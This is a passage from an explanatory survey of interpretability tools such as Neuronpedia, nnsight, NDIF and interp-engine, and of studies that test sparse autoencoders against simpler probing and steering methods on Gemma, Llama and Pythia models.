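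The site also offers steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations to change its behaviour. To steer with a feature, the software adds a multiple of its direction to the stream while the model writes:

x′ = x + αd

The user chooses the strength *α* and compares the steered text with the normal one. If steering with a feature labelled "Star Wars" makes the model bring up Jedi, the feature's direction can influence the output as its label suggests. The top texts cannot establish this because they show only when the feature is active. A weakness of steering is that a large *α* puts the model in a state it would never reach on ordinary text.

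### How language models write and score labels

Both labels for feature 6628 come from a method that OpenAI researchers published in 2023. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) summarises its history. One language model, the explainer, receives texts that strongly activate a neuron or feature, with the activation next to each token, and writes a short description. A second model, the simulator, receives the description and a text without activations, and predicts the activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which would be 1 for a perfect description and about 0 for a useless one.

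Predicting a number for every token is slow and expensive. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) released a free pipeline with five cheaper ways to score a label. *Group-SAE* (2024) describes the two that researchers use most often with it. In detection, the scoring model is given the label and a passage and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, it predicts whether particular tokens activate the feature, which is closer to the original simulation.

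Even the cheaper scoring methods cost much more than writing the labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 features of Llama 3.2 1B, $5 on explanations and $45 on scoring. That is just under 1 cent per feature for the label and just over 8 cents to score it. At those prices, scoring the 50 million explanations that Neuronpedia held in 2025 would have cost about $4 million. Language models have since become much cheaper to run, but the ratio of scoring to labeling costs helps explain why labels are easier to find than evidence that they are accurate.

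When Delisle and Tan labelled features for their study of massive activations, they wrote and tested the labels on separate sets of articles, so that a label could not succeed just by describing one set. The model writing a label was given up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the feature's range of activations. The model scoring it then had to separate up to 50 passages that activated the feature from 50 random ones that did not. Qwen and Mistral, two models from different companies, each wrote labels and scored the other's. This reduces the chance that a label scores well only because the two models share the same tendencies.

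Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that the scorer ranks a random activating passage above a random inactive one. Guessing gives 0.5.

### How a plausible label can mislead

Labels based only on the strongest examples tend to be too narrow. Suppose a feature is very active on Star Wars and weakly active on science fiction in general. The strongest examples would all be about Star Wars, so the label would be too. Weaker examples, like those Delisle and Tan gave the explainer, make this mistake less likely.

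Random negative examples create the opposite problem, because they are too easy. The label "words starting with E" would do well against random passages even if the feature ignored "Elephant", since few random passages mention elephants. Delisle and Tan therefore added harder negatives, in which the feature was inactive but another feature with a similar direction was active. An elephant feature that had absorbed "starts with E" would probably have a similar direction, so this test has a good chance of catching the error. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) is about structural shortcuts in the test examples, which could let a scorer pick out the activating passages without using the label. A simple control is to score each set of passages against a label from a different feature. If the wrong label scores almost as well, the original score is weak evidence that the original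 label is correct.

A label can also correctly describe what activates a feature but leave out how the feature affects the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron in layer 28 pushes the model towards "John" in prompts about the password cracker John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. A researcher who searched the labels for "John" would miss the neuron, and one who started from its label would probably misjudge its role.

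Newer methods take more account of outputs. In June 2025 Neuronpedia introduced one that gives short labels, such as "say" followed by a word, to features that make the model more likely to produce that word. One of Paulo and colleagues' five scoring methods intervenes on a feature and tests whether the effect is interpretable. They found that it could explain features the older methods missed. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions of neurons in four ways, including simulation and writing new inputs.

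For most features, though, the website provides a label and leaves users to check it with the tools provided. A live test on a few near misses is quick and free. Researchers who count thousands of features by their labels, such as "features related to deception", can't check each one this way, so they should at least estimate the labels' error rate on a random sample.

### How nnsight turns code into an experiment

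Neuronpedia is limited to the models and functions it hosts. nnsight is more flexible because it works with any PyTorch model. Its users write ordinary Python code that refers to values inside the model as if those values were already available.

*NNsight and NDIF*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, includes an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt is "The truth is the". Setting three neurons in layer 16 to a value of 10 at the last token makes the model invert its answer, for instance by continuing with "lie" instead of "truth". Apart from loading the model and naming the layer and neurons, the experiment takes three lines:

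```
with lm.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    out = lm.output.save()
```

The first line opens a block in which nnsight collects instructions. The second sets the neurons, and the third asks for the model's output. In the design that the paper describes, nothing runs until the block ends, and the library works in four steps:

1. It builds an outline of the model that has the names and shapes of all its parts but no weights. The user doesn't have to download 16 gigabytes of parameters to write the experiment.
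2. As Python reads the block, nnsight returns a placeholder for each internal value and records every operation on it. Together these operations form the intervention graph.
3. The library connects this graph to the model's own computation. Some connections copy values out of the model, and others put changed values back.
4. It runs the combined computation, attaching hooks only where the experiment needs them and removing them afterwards. It discards intermediate values as soon as no later step needs them, unless the user asked to save them.

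The graph can't use a value from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run, because the model has already finished layer 10 by then. The library can test an experiment on placeholders that have shapes but no data, which catches many mistakes before a compute-heavy run.

Activation patching fits this scheme well. The researcher puts the two John and Mary sentences in one batch, reads a layer's output from the clean sentence and writes it into the corrupted one. nnsight's developers have kept changing the software. Version 0.8.4, from November 2026, requires users to write their interventions in the order the model reaches them.

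### Many users, one loaded model

With `remote=True`, the same code runs on NDIF. nnsight sends the graph to NDIF as a small text file, and NDIF passes it to the machines that hold the model. A very large model's weights are split across several machines, and each machine receives the whole graph but handles only its own part of the weights. NDIF then returns the values the user asked to save.

Running the experiment next to the model avoids moving a lot of data. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 405B has 16,384 dimensions, and the model has 126 layers. At two bytes per number, the stream for a text of 1,000 tokens takes up:

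16,384 × 2 × 1,000 × 126 ≈ 4.1 gigabytes

At 60 megabytes per second, the download would take more than a minute. In a patching experiment, the server can calculate the logit difference and send back only that number.

On a conventional research cluster, each scientist reserves whole machines and loads a separate copy of the model. NDIF keeps one copy loaded and lets many people send it jobs, some of which last a fraction of a second, according to the project's website. Sharing a copy is safe only if one person's changes can't affect anyone else's results. An intervention graph changes values during its own run but not the stored weights. Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, let researchers run any code on the model, so each needed a separate copy.

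NDIF advertises Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J and the image generator FLUX.1 among its models, and can load others on request, including snapshots from training. NDIF's *Get Started* also lists DeepSeek-R1 models and smaller versions of Llama 3.1. Users need a free key, or they can run some experiments in a browser app called Workbench.

NDIF can host only models whose developers publish the weights, which excludes Claude and the main GPT models. *NNsight and NDIF* argues that companies could offer the same kind of access without revealing their weights, and encourages them to do so. NDIF's US government-funded machines are meant for teachers and researchers with an American affiliation or collaborator, but others can install the free server software on their own hardware. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European service built this way, which runs on RTX A6000 graphics cards and handles requests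 in the order they arrive.

### Speed, and the models researchers had studied

*NNsight and NDIF* bases its case for NDIF partly on a survey of which models researchers had studied. The survey covers 184 of the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of the field, those that experimented on the internals of open transformer models. It records the largest model in each paper and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% had used only models that scored below 40%.

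The gap in size had also grown. In 2019 and 2020, the median open model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

These figures are decent evidence that interpretability research lagged behind the models available. The typical model studied was probably even smaller than they suggest, since the survey counted only the largest model in each paper. But the sample comes from one review's reference list, and where a model had no MMLU score, the researchers estimated it from models of similar size. The survey also can't show why people chose small models, though the researchers suspect engineering barriers. Remote access lowers those barriers, but newcomers still have other reasons to stay with GPT-2 small.

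It is unclear how far NDIF has changed this. *NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports a 40% gap in MMLU performance between commonly studied models and frontier systems, but it apparently relies on the same survey, since the number of papers is identical. The project counts more than 100 universities and laboratories and over 1,000 research citations, though a citation could come from someone who ran nnsight on GPT-2 or never used it.

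The evidence on speed is more direct. On a machine with four H100 GPUs, the researchers timed how long each library took to load a model and to patch activations for 32 sentences from the indirect-object task:

| Time in seconds | GPT-2 XL | Gemma 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading, nnsight | 3.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Loading, TransformerLens | 9.0 | 21.6 | 20.6 |
| Patching, nnsight | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
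| Patching, TransformerLens | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

On the two larger models there was practically no difference in patching. TransformerLens took about three times as long to load, probably because it converted the weights to its own format, which version 3 no longer does by default.

The researchers then compared NDIF with running nnsight on their own machine, using a family of models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Loading time rose almost in proportion to model size locally but was negligible on NDIF, where the models were already loaded. Sending a request to NDIF added a roughly constant delay, so patching was faster there from about 3 billion parameters upwards. For GPT-2 small, a laptop or a Colab notebook is still the better choice.

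They also tested Petals, an earlier service in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers. Petals and NDIF were about equally fast at ordinary text processing, but NDIF was much faster at patching because Petals had to send activations to the user and back.

### interp-engine and errors in shared software

On 31 August 2026 Neuronpedia released interp-engine, the software that runs its models. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes 34 standard hook points that have the same names in every supported architecture, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. By default, interp-engine runs on vLLM, a program that companies use to serve language models to many users at once. Ordinary vLLM exposes only the residual stream to researchers, and interp-engine adds the other hook points while keeping most of vLLM's speed.

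Lin reports that for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open model, interp-engine has more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's Transformers library. In a demonstration that read the model's internal state as it generated text, the advantage was about sevenfold. Throughput usually measures total work across many requests, so a website with thousands of visitors may gain far more than one researcher with one prompt. Transformers is also a slow baseline. nnsight can use vLLM too, and comparing interp-engine with nnsight on vLLM would be more useful to someone choosing between the two libraries.

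Lin's team checked the outputs of more than 50 models against Transformers and other interpretability engines, and "discovered and helped resolve multiple incorrect outputs in other engines". Lin doesn't name the engines or the errors, so researchers can't tell from the announcement which earlier results to repeat. But the comparison scripts are public, so they can test the software they use now.

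In a better-documented case, Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that version 4.54 of Transformers changed what the layers of Qwen and Llama models return, causing silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Before the update, each layer returned a tuple whose first item was the activations, so researchers wrote `output[0]` to get them. After it, the layer returned the activations directly, and `output[0]` selected only those for the first prompt in the batch.

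Suppose a researcher wants to erase the last token's vector in each of eight prompts and writes `output[0][:, -1] = 0`. This works in the old version, but in the new one it sets a single coordinate to zero at every token of the first prompt and leaves the other seven prompts unchanged. The code runs without an error and the model's answers hardly change, so the researcher may conclude that the layer is unimportant.

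Like a flaw in a shared SAE suite, one such update can affect many studies at once, but one fix also reaches everyone. Dumas's library, nnterp, detected the change on the day of the update because, whenever it loads a model, it checks that activations have the expected shapes, attention weights sum to 1, and an intervention changes the output. Dumas calls these sanity checks and warns that subtler bugs may get through.

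Comparing engines reveals mistakes only to the extent that the engines were written independently. nnsight, nnterp and the new TransformerLens all run Hugging Face's code, so a mistake in that code would appear in all three, and comparing them would not reveal it. The old TransformerLens had mismatches, but it gave researchers a second implementation to compare with. interp-engine now offers something similar through vLLM, as long as its developers investigate discrepancies instead of assuming that Hugging Face is right. For an individual study, the easiest precaution is to record the version of every library and repeat the main result in a second engine.

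### Who pays

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds NDIF. Northeastern University develops it, and the models run on Delta, an NSF-supported supercomputer at the University of Illinois. In a post on PyTorch's developer forum, the nnsight team said the NSF award would let them hire engineers to build the service. Open Philanthropy and other private funders supported several of the researchers.

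Neuronpedia relies on philanthropy. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks from AI, paid for a year of Lin's work in 2024. Lin also credits funding from AISTOF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia and SAELens, accepts public donations through a sponsoring charity. Lin expected the faster engine to allow larger models and higher usage limits for each visitor, which suggests that computing costs had constrained the site.

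Many other projects depend on these services. eDIF, nnterp and Workbench are all built on nnsight, and the ARENA course teaches it. Researchers link to Neuronpedia's feature pages as evidence in their write-ups, and some of those links would break if the site closed. Lin's release of the code and data reduces that risk, since another group could restore the database on its own machines. NDIF's code is also free, but a new host would need the hardware to run it, which for a model like Llama 3.1 405B means at least 11 large GPUs.

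## What outsiders found with released autoencoders

By late 2024, anyone could download Gemma Scope's sparse autoencoders (SAEs), look up their features on Neuronpedia and test them on Gemma 2. Researchers soon used them to discover something about hallucination that also held in another company's model. In early 2025, other groups compared the same SAEs with simpler methods for detecting concepts and steering models, and the simpler methods usually performed better.

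### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

When asked where an obscure basketball player was born, a language model may admit that it doesn't know or make up a birthplace. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features in Gemma 2 that affect which it does. Javier Ferrando, in Barcelona, and Oscar Obeso, at ETH Zürich, did the study in the MATS mentoring programme with Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who had both helped to make Gemma Scope. Ferrando had already led the 2024 *Primer* on the inner workings of language models, and Obeso had co-written a paper showing that a single direction controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests. Their study appeared less than four months after Gemma Scope.

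They took 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a free database of facts, and asked Gemma 2 about them, for example who directed a film or which country a city is in. If the model got at least two facts right, they counted the name as known. If it got every fact wrong, they counted it as unknown, and they dropped the names in between. They then recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of each name and gave every feature a score:

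separation score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85, the difference between the two shares. For features that respond to known names, the subtraction is reversed. Ferrando and colleagues ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types of name, so a feature that responded only to unknown films could not rank first. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens.

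In Gemma 2 2B, the top known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan", and the top unknown-name feature is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two features also distinguish the film *12 Angry Men* from an invented *20 Angry Men*, and the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine" from a "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As they had predicted, the unknown-name features were more active on these titles and the known-name features were less active.

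To see whether the features affect behaviour, they steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. With the unknown-name feature turned up, the model refused nearly every question. With the known-name feature turned up, it refused slightly less often than usual, and in one example it invented an answer about a player who doesn't exist. The vector they added was about twice the size of the residual stream, so they ran the same test with ten random features at the same layer and strength to measure the effect of any intervention that large.

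In another experiment, researchers changed the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is probably the best evidence that the chat model uses the direction, because the experiment removed something from the model instead of forcing it into an unusual state with a large push.

The researchers also traced part of the mechanism. Some attention heads in the later layers copy facts about a name to the end of the question, and these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced the heads' attention even to known names, and steering with the known-name feature increased it. Google had trained the SAEs on the base model, so the features' effect on the chat model suggests that chat training reused an existing mechanism.

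Ferrando and colleagues found similar but weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B, for which they used Llama Scope, the SAEs from Fudan University. Steering only slightly changed the model's answer when they asked it directly whether it was sure it knew a name. They also looked for a feature that predicts mistakes before the model answers. The best one they found, in an SAE that Joseph Bloom had released for an older Gemma chat model, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. On ordinary text, it responds to phrases about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation.

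This work is much stronger than a typical case study because it covers three models and four types of name, and tests causation as well as correlation. It leaves open whether the SAEs were necessary. The researchers began with labelled lists of known and unknown names, which could also be used to train an ordinary probe. Their main experiments compared the features with random ones, but not with a probe.

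### Mistakes in other people's datasets

Released SAEs have also helped researchers find errors in data. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, MIT students who were also in MATS, came across some while testing SAEs for another purpose. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), they and their colleagues noticed that one feature in a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. They compared the feature's activations with the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Many of the sentences that were labeled grammatical but activated the feature were actually ungrammatical.

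The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so some of the 25% may be mistakes by the language models. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, the single SAE feature did considerably better than an ordinary probe trained on CoLA, probably because the probe had learned from the wrong labels, while the SAE was trained without labels. Over all the sentences, however, the two were about equally accurate. The researchers later found that the ordinary probe could also identify mislabelled sentences.

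A feature that responds mostly to punctuation distinguished human from ChatGPT texts in one collection with an AUROC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a classifier could score well without learning anything about style. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar flaw in 2025 while building a detector for harmful requests. One of the best features for telling harmful requests from harmless ones responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the formatting, but were unsure they would have noticed the problem if they had used only probes.

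Two groups have used the same technique on three datasets and found real faults each time. SAEs are convenient for this work because Neuronpedia already has labels and example texts for the features. An SAE also divides the difference between two sets of texts into several parts that a person can inspect separately, while a probe gives a single score.

### AxBench

The first large test against simpler methods came from Stanford in January 2025. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting a concept in text and of steering a model to write about it. The tests used two layers in each of the 2B and 9B chat versions of Gemma 2, with 500 concepts per layer taken from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features.

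For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 texts that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so the training data for a concept cost under a cent. The test set also contained harder negatives, in which a related word appears in another sense. For the concept of river banks, for example, such a text might mention a savings bank.

The simplest of the competing methods, difference in means, requires only subtraction:

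direction = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

To test steering, the researchers gave the model ten everyday instructions for each concept. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

overall = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

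Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat "baseball" endlessly. Because each steering method works best at a different strength, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, used half the instructions to choose the best one, and reported the score on the other half.

These are the average scores for the main methods:

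| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its Neuronpedia label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
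| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The two SAE rows differ in how the researchers chose the feature. In the first, they used whichever feature Neuronpedia had labelled with the concept. In the second, they used the training examples to find the feature that detected the concept best, which raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 and closed about 90% of the gap to difference in means. Much of the problem therefore came from the labels, since the SAEs often had a suitable feature under another label. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor SAE results are partly due to Neuronpedia's automatic labels, which tend to describe individual words instead of broader ideas.

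The better-chosen features still did no better than counting words at detection, which suggests that much of the detection test depends on vocabulary. They also scored slightly lower on steering. A good detector may be a poor steering direction. The linear probe is a clearer example, with nearly the best detection score and one of the worst steering scores.

The practical way to get a chat model to write about a particular subject is to ask it. Prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Difference in means is a fairer comparison for the SAEs, since both methods steer by adding one direction to the model's activations. It beat the SAEs on both tasks using only 144 examples.

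### A reply with different labels

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen of the Technical University of Denmark offered what they call a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They suspected that AxBench had judged the SAEs by bad labels, so they replaced Neuronpedia's descriptions with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users mark their posts with topics such as "baseball".

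For each feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active. They then looked for a matching tag, one where the feature was active on many tokens in most posts with the tag and in few posts without it. They discarded rare tags and features that seemed to have little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They repeated this for 11 forums and two layers of Gemma 2 9B. They left one layer and four of the forums out of the method's development to avoid tuning it to its own test.

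On several forums, the features Jørgensen and Hansen chose steered the model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Random features with their Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported, so a more lenient test can't explain the improvement. Better labels explain only part of it, because the chosen features still steered better than random ones when both had their original Neuronpedia labels.

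The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts, which are more complex than the tags. Prompting improved with the simpler tags, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested the features that best matched any tag, while AxBench started from a concept and needed a feature for it. Their result shows that Gemma Scope contains good steering directions for some common topics, but a person who needs one particular concept may still not find a direction for it. They also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept, so the two tests may differ less on this point than Jørgensen and Hansen suggest.

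Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it for products. They see it mainly as a way to check labels. Their features steered almost as well without the step that selected for influence on the output. A label that came only from reading text therefore often predicted what the feature would make the model write, which is good news for interpretability. The work was also cheap. They developed the code on an RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming computers, which could run the full procedure for some of the forums.

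Other researchers have studied what makes a feature good for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) tested SAEs of several designs and found a gap between how interpretable features are and how well they steer. Jørgensen and Hansen cite it as finding that the link between the two is strongest in very sparse SAEs, but they themselves saw little difference between sparse and denser ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that steering with several similar features works better than steering with one. That would make sense if SAEs often split a concept among several features.

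*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) isolates the effect of sparsity by comparing an SAE with an otherwise identical autoencoder whose penalty doesn't favour sparse activations. Both moved the model towards the target about equally well, but the SAE moved it less with respect to other targets. Sparsity may therefore reduce side effects even where it doesn't make steering stronger. The experiment used purpose-built autoencoders, so released ones may not share this advantage.

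### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes work better when trained on SAE features. An ordinary probe can use every dimension of an activation, so it can learn patterns that predict the label only by accident. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on such patterns, especially when data are scarce or unreliable.

The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and took the activation at the last token. For the SAE probes, they selected the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on those. They compared these probes with five kinds of classifier trained directly on the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural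 network.

With so many methods and tasks, SAE probes would sometimes win by luck, so the researchers imitated someone choosing a method without seeing the test answers. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of the five ordinary methods, then chose again with the SAE probes added, and measured whether the second choice did better on separate test data. They call this the "quiver of arrows" approach because it tests whether a new arrow improves the whole quiver.

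With up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then tried conditions that should have favoured SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half the labels at random. Flipping labels made the validation data unreliable too, so in that condition they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. The main results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B.

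They also tested eight tasks on text that differed from the training data, such as translations or passages with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French ones. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French. This showed that the feature depended heavily on the English words and not only on the idea of a living room.

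Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in 2024, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to work out why their own result differed. Anthropic had taken each feature's highest value across all the tokens in a text. On 60 of their tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues found that this raised the SAE probes' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes in that comparison still used only the last token. When the researchers added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%, which meant that more than half of the apparent wins had come from a weak baseline.

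The researchers had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, but their promising results repeatedly failed to hold up. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, they write that these results had "initially tricked" them, and that the improvements disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

### Detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

Smith and colleagues studied how to detect when a user wants help with something harmful, which has a direct use in safety. They trained detectors on activations from the 9B chat version of Gemma 2, using 4,046 examples that included some disguised harmful requests. They tested the detectors on 3,850 examples from other sources, with disguises absent from the training data. The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of words in an alarming text. A detector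 that had only learned to recognise alarming words or familiar disguises should therefore fail.

An ordinary linear probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the changed data. Single SAE features did much worse. Probes with about 20 features fit the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but contrary to what the researchers had expected, they did distinctly worse on the changed data.

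They checked two possible explanations. The first was that Gemma Scope's chat SAEs had not been trained on real conversations. Training them further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The second was that 20 features were too few, so they trained a probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction of the activation, which uses all the active features. This probe scored 0.048 lower than a probe on the original activation on the changed data, but only 0.002 lower on familiar test data. The SAE had therefore discarded information that mattered mainly on the changed data.

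The comparison covered only one task, and it was slightly unfair to the SAEs. The team had used SAE features to remove the question-mark problem and other formatting differences from the data, which also helped the ordinary probe. Smith and colleagues point out that "harmful intent" may depend on the judgement of the people who wrote the labels, in which case even a perfect SAE might not have a small set of features for it. But the linear probe was nearly perfect, which is some evidence against that explanation. The result of the comparison was one of several that led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

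### Features in networks that have learned nothing

The tests above measure whether SAEs are useful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and two colleagues at the University of Bristol examined whether good label scores show that an SAE has found something the model learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A model with random weights has learned nothing about language, so any features in it must come from the text or the architecture.

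They made the random versions in three ways. The first was Pythia's published snapshot from before training. For the second, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of similar size to the trained ones. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained vectors for each token. As a control, they also ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE and score the labels.

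In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the scores for the noise control were close to chance. The scoring method can therefore detect when there is no structure to find, but here it could not show whether the structure came from training. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with Anthropic's earlier finding that label scores distinguish trained from random single-layer networks.

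One possible explanation is that language is already sparse and that random layers keep it that way. Suppose that an input *x* is a mixture of many rarely active quantities *z*, combined by a matrix *D*. Multiplying it by random weights *W* gives:

x = Dz + noise

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The output is a mixture of the same sparse quantities, with a different matrix. An SAE could recover those quantities and produce features with sensible labels, although the network has computed nothing useful. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random networks might make data sparser, but they did not establish which effect explains the results for Pythia.

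Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't prove SAEs succeed on trained models, not that SAEs fail on them. An early version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title makes a narrower claim that fits the evidence better.

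Smith and colleagues describe another way averages can mislead. Imagine an SAE in which a few unreadable features do all the reconstruction and thousands of others each respond to one pair of adjacent words. The average label score would be excellent, but a person looking at the active features on a typical text would mostly see the unreadable ones. They recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often. This would give the imaginary SAE a low score, but probably not a random network, whose simple features also have accurate labels.

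### How released parts helped the critics

These critics all relied on open releases. Wu and colleagues tested Gemma Scope's SAEs and Neuronpedia's labels, and set the steering strength using each feature's highest activation, which they looked up on Neuronpedia. Kantamneni and colleagues tested Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Heap and colleagues trained their own SAEs, but used open releases including the Pythia snapshots and EleutherAI's code for training SAEs and scoring labels.

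The released SAEs made the criticism cheap to produce and harder to dismiss. A university group could not have paid to train SAEs on the scale of Gemma Scope for a test that might come out negative. Wu and colleagues tested what they considered the best SAEs available for Gemma models. If they had trained a few small SAEs of their own, defenders could have blamed the training. Jørgensen and Hansen were also able to answer Wu and colleagues using the same SAEs and benchmark.

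Kantamneni and colleagues at MIT tried to explain Anthropic's result without the single dataset behind it, which they could not obtain. They found that SAE probes win on a small fraction of tasks and suggested that Anthropic's might be one of them, but they had no way to check.

Some of the critics had worked on Gemma Scope themselves. They include Nanda and Rajamanoharan, who co-authored both the MIT study and the entity study, and seven of the eight people who wrote up DeepMind's negative results. Hostility to the method is therefore unlikely to explain the findings. The studies are also less independent of one another, since several share advisers as well as SAEs. Most of the evidence about steering and changed data comes from the first Gemma Scope, and Google later changed the training method.

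There is little evidence that newer autoencoder designs are better for probing. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including the Matryoshka design. Newer designs tended to score slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Looking for what nobody has named

Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) that most of these tests used SAEs for the wrong task. In probing and steering, the researcher already knows the concept, such as baseball or harmful intent, and can collect examples of it, so a method that learns from those examples should be expected to do better. In other tasks, the goal is to find a concept nobody has thought of, so no one can train a probe for it. For example, an auditor may want to know what biases a model's decisions,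 or a medical researcher may want to know what in a set of records predicts an illness.

The distinction fits the evidence fairly well. Other methods beat SAEs in AxBench and in the tests of probes, where researchers chose the concepts in advance. SAEs were most helpful for finding faults in datasets, where nobody knew what to look for. Despite their negative results, Smith and colleagues also mention generating hypotheses about labelled texts as a promising use.

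Kantamneni and colleagues' baselines count against this view, because ordinary probes revealed the same faults in CoLA and in the ChatGPT texts. However, the researchers found those faults with SAEs first, so they knew what to look for when they used probes. Their result shows that a probe can confirm a discovery, but not that someone using only probes would have made it. A fairer test would plant several faults in a dataset and give it to separate teams, some with SAEs and some without, that weren't told what the faults were.

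The entity study falls between the two kinds of task. Ferrando and colleagues supplied the distinction between known and unknown names, and a probe could have learned it from the same lists. They did not know in advance that a single feature would cover players, films, cities and songs, or that it would control refusals in the chat model. Peng and colleagues could reasonably count that part as a discovery, but the evidence for SAEs would be stronger if someone showed that a direction from a probe didn't have the same effects.

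### SAEBench and MIB

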